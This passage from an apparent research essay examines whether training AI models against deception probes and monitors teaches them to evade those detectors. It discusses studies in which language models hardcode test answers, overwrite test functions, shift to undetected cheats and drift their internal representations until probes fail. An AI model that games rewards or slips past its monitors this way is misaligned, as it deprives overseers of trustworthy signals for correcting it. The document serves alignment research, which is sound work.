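These could all be innocent mistakes, but Byrnes points out that people also have a motive to make them. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to end that displeasure. It's often easier to look away and think about something else. People can also convince themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, less than a person, or better off than is really the case. Sympathy Reward can therefore lead people to ignore suffering as well as to relieve it.

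Sympathy also makes mistakes in the other direction, as when someone worries about a teddy bear. Byrnes thinks people have much less motive to make these mistakes. In principle, they could seek out imaginary happy creatures to share their joy, but he struggles to find examples.

He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, his name for the pleasure people get when friends and people they admire seem to think well of them, and the displeasure they get when those people seem to disapprove. Paying attention to the friend lets them imagine being seen as compassionate, which is pleasant. Approval Reward may also explain why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they knew about it, since sympathy alone should only take away the bad feeling.

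Approval Reward isn't a dependable safeguard, however. In a comment on the same post, Byrnes notes that some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness, so the effect depends largely on whom a person wants to impress. Because the reward is for thoughts, people can also get it by thinking the right ones, without impressing anyone. *Social drives 2*, which *Reward Function Design* excerpts, suggests that a typical person might think about how they look to other people 10,000 times a day (the number is a guess) and get a small reward each time. An AGI could likewise learn to imagine human approval without doing anything to earn it.

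Byrnes's other main answer is involuntary attention, meaning attention that the brain's main reward-learning system doesn't control. For example, a badly itching arm is hard to ignore. A parent whose child has missed curfew may likewise keep imagining accidents and arrests, even though the thoughts are unpleasant. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention on a friend in trouble. Byrnes adds that love and a general drive to think about other people may help too.

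Involuntary attention seems the most promising of these for AI design, because the system's desires don't control it. Developers might be able to force an AGI to keep considering the people a plan would affect, even when doing so lowers its reward. But involuntary attention can also mislead, since most of the disasters that the parent at the window imagines haven't happened. And an AGI forced to think about people could still think about them in a way that the detector doesn't recognize.

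### Is the brain's detector simply robust?

A commenter on the February post suggested a simpler explanation for why compassion works. The brain's detector may just be very hard to fool, because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for so many other things. If so, separating beliefs from desires might add little protection.

Byrnes disagreed. He doesn't think the detector is very robust even in humans, and he thinks it would be hopeless without the separation. He also said the usefulness of an accurate model is irrelevant, because someone whose thinking has gotten around the detector can still understand perfectly well what other people feel. That understanding no longer triggers the innate reaction, so it has little or no effect on what the person wants.

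Byrnes's main example is the social behavior of many smart autistic adults. He suggests that their innate reactions to other people, such as the arousal caused by eye contact, are overwhelmingly strong. From early childhood, they learn to prevent these reactions by avoiding eye contact and by unconsciously controlling their attention in subtler ways. As adults, they may know that someone is angry at them without having the immediate gut reaction most people would have. Some become better than average at predicting other people's behavior, using the same general reasoning that people apply to car engines.

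This is Byrnes's conjecture about autism, and he concedes that his other examples may be less controversial. If he is right, a brain can learn to avoid its own detector without losing any of the knowledge the detector was supposed to respond to.

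## Does the argument carry over to language models?

Byrnes worries about the gradient that runs backwards through the detector into the activations it reads. This gradient exists only if engineers differentiate the detector's score. They can instead put the score into the reward for reinforcement learning, as Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues did in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of language models trained against deception probes. The paper showed that the usual algorithms then send no gradient through the probe.

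### What the reward does to the weights

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which compare several answers that the model writes to the same prompt. For an answer y to a prompt x, the update is

Δθ = η · A(y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer, and its gradient shows how to change the weights to make the answer more likely. The advantage A(y) is a single number. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, it is roughly

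A(y) = (r(y) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with r(y) = R(task) − λD(h). The probe's score can therefore enlarge, shrink or reverse the step for a whole answer. But the derivative ∂D/∂h appears nowhere, so the algorithm never learns which change in the activations would quiet the probe. Strictly speaking, the exact gradient of the expected reward does have a second term containing that derivative, because the activations depend on the weights. Policy-gradient algorithms leave it out, since they treat each reward as a fixed number.

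The model can still learn to evade the probe. Suppose it writes four programs that all pass their tests, and each earns 1, minus a penalty of 1 if it triggers the probe. Two programs cheat and trigger the probe, one cheats without triggering it, and one is honest. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces the undetected cheat as strongly as the honest program. Byrnes conceded this case in his February 13 footnote, and the model in the OpenAI experiment could learn to evade its monitor in the same way, even though the monitor passed it no gradient.

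A language model trained this way also avoids the most direct failure, but it differs from Byrnes's design in which weights the reward changes. The reward trains only the critic in his design, whereas in a language model ∇θ log πθ usually covers all the weights being trained, including those that produce the activations the probe reads. Making an answer more likely can therefore, as a side effect, change how the model represents deception.

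### Honest models, evasive models and drifting probes

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe can fail. A model may learn to write deceptive text that the probe scores as harmless, even when the original model, without this training, processes the text. Or the model's representations may change so that the probe no longer flags text it would have flagged before.

They tested this on a coding task in which the model has to write a Python function but can see the test case used to score it. The model can cheat by hardcoding the expected answer instead of computing it. Besides the probe penalty, they used a standard KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs become less like the original model's.

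Raising either penalty made training more likely to produce an honest model. The KL penalty helps because the original model would rarely produce hardcoded answers or the convoluted text that gets them past a probe. For all four models in the study, when both penalties were high enough, the trained models were honest and passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. With weaker penalties, some models learned to evade the probe, and by the end of training these often had lower probe scores than the honest ones. A developer who chose the model with the lowest score could therefore have chosen a dishonest one.

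The probes could also fail when nobody trained against them. In another experiment, the researchers left the probe out of the reward and penalized long answers, which made hardcoding the best strategy. They measured general deception probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The general probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, and fitting new ones to the trained model on the same general examples did not fix this. But a new probe trained on examples of hardcoding reached 1.00.

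The information was still in the activations, then, but the model no longer seemed to represent hardcoding as deception. The share of its responses that called hardcoding acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. This resembles Byrnes's worry that desires can reshape concepts, except that here the reward changed the relevant weights directly.

Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift, which supports the technique. But it also suggests that a probe can become unreliable even if developers never train on it. A fresh probe scored perfectly, but the researchers needed labeled examples of hardcoding to train it, and developers don't have such examples for misbehavior they haven't discovered.

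Gupta and Jenner did find changes in the activations in a harsher experiment, described in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025). They rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to catch. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so it couldn't all have come from the wording. Unlike the coding task, their task offered no honest way to earn a high reward, which probably explains much of the difference. Results from tasks where honesty is easy may therefore not carry over to tasks where it is hard.

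### A probe penalty that worked

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Aria Wong, advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, tested a probe on a different kind of cheating. She trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the model learned to use the loophole within about 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards used it in 79% of its answers.

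Wong then subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, whenever a probe flagged an answer as a hack. The model didn't learn to hack in any of the three runs, and the final hacking rate was 0%, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. For comparison, she used a ground-truth monitor that she made wrong 10% of the time. With that monitor, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Wong suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking, but she didn't establish this.

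The failed run shows why the size of the penalty matters. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty was 3. A hack that got caught therefore earned 0.5 and a hack that got through earned 3.5. With nine in ten caught, hacking earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed earned only 0.5, so training favored hacking over honest failure. Wong calculates that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1. It would also have punished innocent answers more severely when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

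A minority of runs showed signs that the model was evading the monitor. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, but it changed little in other runs. Wong examined two of the hacking runs, one monitored by a probe and the other by a language-model judge, and found changes in the answers that may have helped hacks get past the monitor. In both runs, she had discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them. (The main text of her post once calls the probe run a penalty run, but the appendix and the results contradict this.) Discarding answers doesn't train the model to avoid hacking, and when the monitor discards most answers, the few hacks it misses dominate the update. With so few runs, Wong couldn't tell whether the model was learning to evade the monitor or the monitor was failing for other reasons.

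### A frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire trained the open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. If h₀(y) stands for the frozen copy's activations on a text y, the probe's score, D(h₀(y)), depends only on y. The trained model can therefore raise its reward by writing different text, but not by representing the same text differently.

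One probe in the system finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their grades serve as the reward. To discourage the model from writing strange text that happens to score well with a probe, the researchers multiplied the grade by the original model's ratings of the text's legibility and relevance.

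The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, is for the trained model with the probing system still running and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. Much of the reduction didn't require the training. The original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections did about as well as the trained model with its corrections kept outside the answer, which hallucinated 31% less.

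After training, the probes still worked on the trained model's activations. Goodfire takes this as early evidence that developers can train with some interpretability techniques without ruining them for monitoring. But this was a mild case, because admitting ignorance is easy for a model to learn, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimization might change the result. They spent about $3,800 computing rewards this way for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000.

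A less obvious drawback of the frozen copy is that it shows how an older model represents the text, not the trained model's internal state when it wrote the text. Two models with opposite motives would get the same reward for the same text, so this reward is close to what Byrnes calls behaviorist. That hardly matters for factual errors, but it would matter a great deal for deception, where developers might want a probe because an honest model and a scheming one can write identical answers.

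### Ranking the designs

williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, argues that designs like these differ greatly in how much honesty they produce for each bit of damage to the detector. The pseudonymous author ranked four of them in a comment that March. Here they are from least to most favorable, with the ways in which each could still go wrong:

| Design | What the detector's score changes | How the score could fall without better behavior |
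|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the probe | The activations, directly | The model represents the same deception differently |
| Probe as reward | The probability of each sampled answer | Undetected deception earns reward, or representations drift |
| Probe on a frozen copy | The probability of each sampled answer | The model writes deceptive text that the copy's probe misses |
| Byrnes's separation | The critic's scores for plans | The system finds an undetected plan, or its desires influence what it learns |

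williawa's reason for preferring the second design to the first is that reinforcement learning selects from what the model already does. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 answers as hacks. Nearly all the other 16 really are honest, so the reward mostly strengthens honesty. williawa grants that this probably fails against a superintelligence that is actively trying to subvert the probe.

Training against a detector can fail much sooner if the detector's mistakes follow a pattern. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with three ways to cheat, and penalized it using a program that could recognize only one of them. At the start, one of the two kinds the program couldn't recognize appeared in 1.6% of answers. By the end, the model had stopped using the detectable kind, and this undetected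 kind had become its main way of cheating, appearing in about 26% of answers.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* ranked the two designs differently, expecting that using the probe as a reward would do more damage than sending gradients through it. He thought gradients would probably break only that probe, whereas a model that learned through reward to keep its thinking from triggering a probe might become harder for other probes to read as well. None of these experiments compares the two designs on the same task, so their order in the ranking is still a guess about which kind of damage spreads further.

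williawa puts Byrnes's design at the top but thinks it will be "quite hard" to use with language models, or with anything first trained to predict text and then adjusted by further training. A language model has no separate critic to which engineers could confine the reward.

### Could gradient routing separate them?

One commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, apparently the researcher Alex Cloud, suggested creating the separation artificially. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, had introduced a way to control where in a network learning happens. Engineers multiply the gradient by a mask m that depends on the training example:

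Δθ = η · m ⊙ [A(y) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)]

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight's update is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. For rewards from a detector, the entry would be 1 for weights that hold desires and 0 for weights that hold beliefs.

The commenter pointed out that nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or how to add them without making the model less capable. Engineers might have to build in the division during initial training, or they might be able to find it afterwards with interpretability tools. The training might also still work against the detector, though less directly.

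A language model's structure adds a difficulty because each layer's activations depend on the weights in every earlier layer. The weights for desires would therefore have to come after the layer the detector reads. Engineers could do this crudely by freezing the early layers and training only the later ones. The detector's reading of any given text would then never change, just as with a frozen copy. But the early layers would also stop learning, whereas Byrnes's world-model is supposed to keep learning from its prediction errors.

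Ward and colleagues, including Cloud, have since tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning on language models, but they used it to separate wanted from unwanted behavior. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of weights to the model. When a monitor flags an answer, that answer updates only one set, which the researchers delete after training. Other answers update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so an answer that cheats gets the same reward whether or not it is flagged.

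On the arithmetic puzzles, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training. Once the researchers deleted the set, every kind of cheating fell almost to zero, including those the monitor couldn't recognize. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

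Part of the explanation is that the model found the detectable cheat first. That cheat kept earning reward, so training did little to push the model toward others. The deleted weights may also have absorbed some of what the model learned from undetected cheating, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. The method fails if learning about detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kinds. In reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with simple rule-based monitors, and in tasks they had chosen because penalties fail there.

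GRAFT suggests a different use for an unreliable detector, though it doesn't show whether beliefs and desires can be separated. Because the detector only directs the learning, developers could let the model keep cheating in a part of the network they plan to throw away.

### Keeping something back for the test

Even a training method that works uses up the detector as an independent test. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a commenter offered a simple model of what is at stake. Let a newly trained AI be aligned with probability p_a, misaligned and catchable with probability p_c, and misaligned and uncatchable with probability p_u. If a company uses the detector only as a test, and keeps training new models until one passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

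p_u / (1 − p_c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Testing alone then gives a misaligned model 0.1/0.6 of the time, or about 17%. Now suppose that the company trains against the detector, and that a fraction f of the catchable models learn to evade it while the rest become aligned. The chance of misalignment is then 0.1 + 0.4f, so training is safer than testing only if f is below one sixth.

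That standard is demanding, although the comparison favors testing by assuming that companies would discard failed models as often as necessary. williawa objected that real models aren't wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, and that what matters is how training changes a single model's various tendencies. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but the comparison still shows why partial success might not be enough.

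*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues for training on some measures and reserving others, a compromise Goodfire also suggested. The reserved measures need to be independent enough that they don't share the training detector's blind spots. Two probes for the same direction in the activations would offer little protection. The drift in *The Obfuscation Atlas* makes independence harder to achieve, because ordinary training degraded the general deception probes without anyone optimizing against them. Developers would have to check that a reserved detector still works, which would require some known cases of misbehavior.

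Nanda argues for doing the research because all alignment training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as stand-ins but reject internal states. Internal states might even be better for some questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He also thinks critics overrate the interpretability tools they want to protect, since he trusts no existing lie detector and interpretability isn't yet an established test of a model's safety.

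He thinks a detector has a reasonable chance of working when good behavior is easier to learn than evasion. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Retraining would probably make the training more effective, but each new probe puts more pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general. If developers train against one fixed probe, they can probably still fit a new one afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to honesty in their experiments, which gives developers little reason to take that risk.

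Nanda expects no immediate danger from publishing such research because using model internals would complicate the training systems at leading laboratories. One commenter replied that he could add a probe to the reward in a few days. Another worried about what laboratories would do with a method that appeared to stop reward hacking. He expected them to adopt it unless someone had proved that it caused obfuscation, though he thought they should require evidence that it didn't. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily run that test, and that he would probably assign it to one of his students. He added that interpretability includes many techniques, and breaking one kind of probe might leave the others intact.
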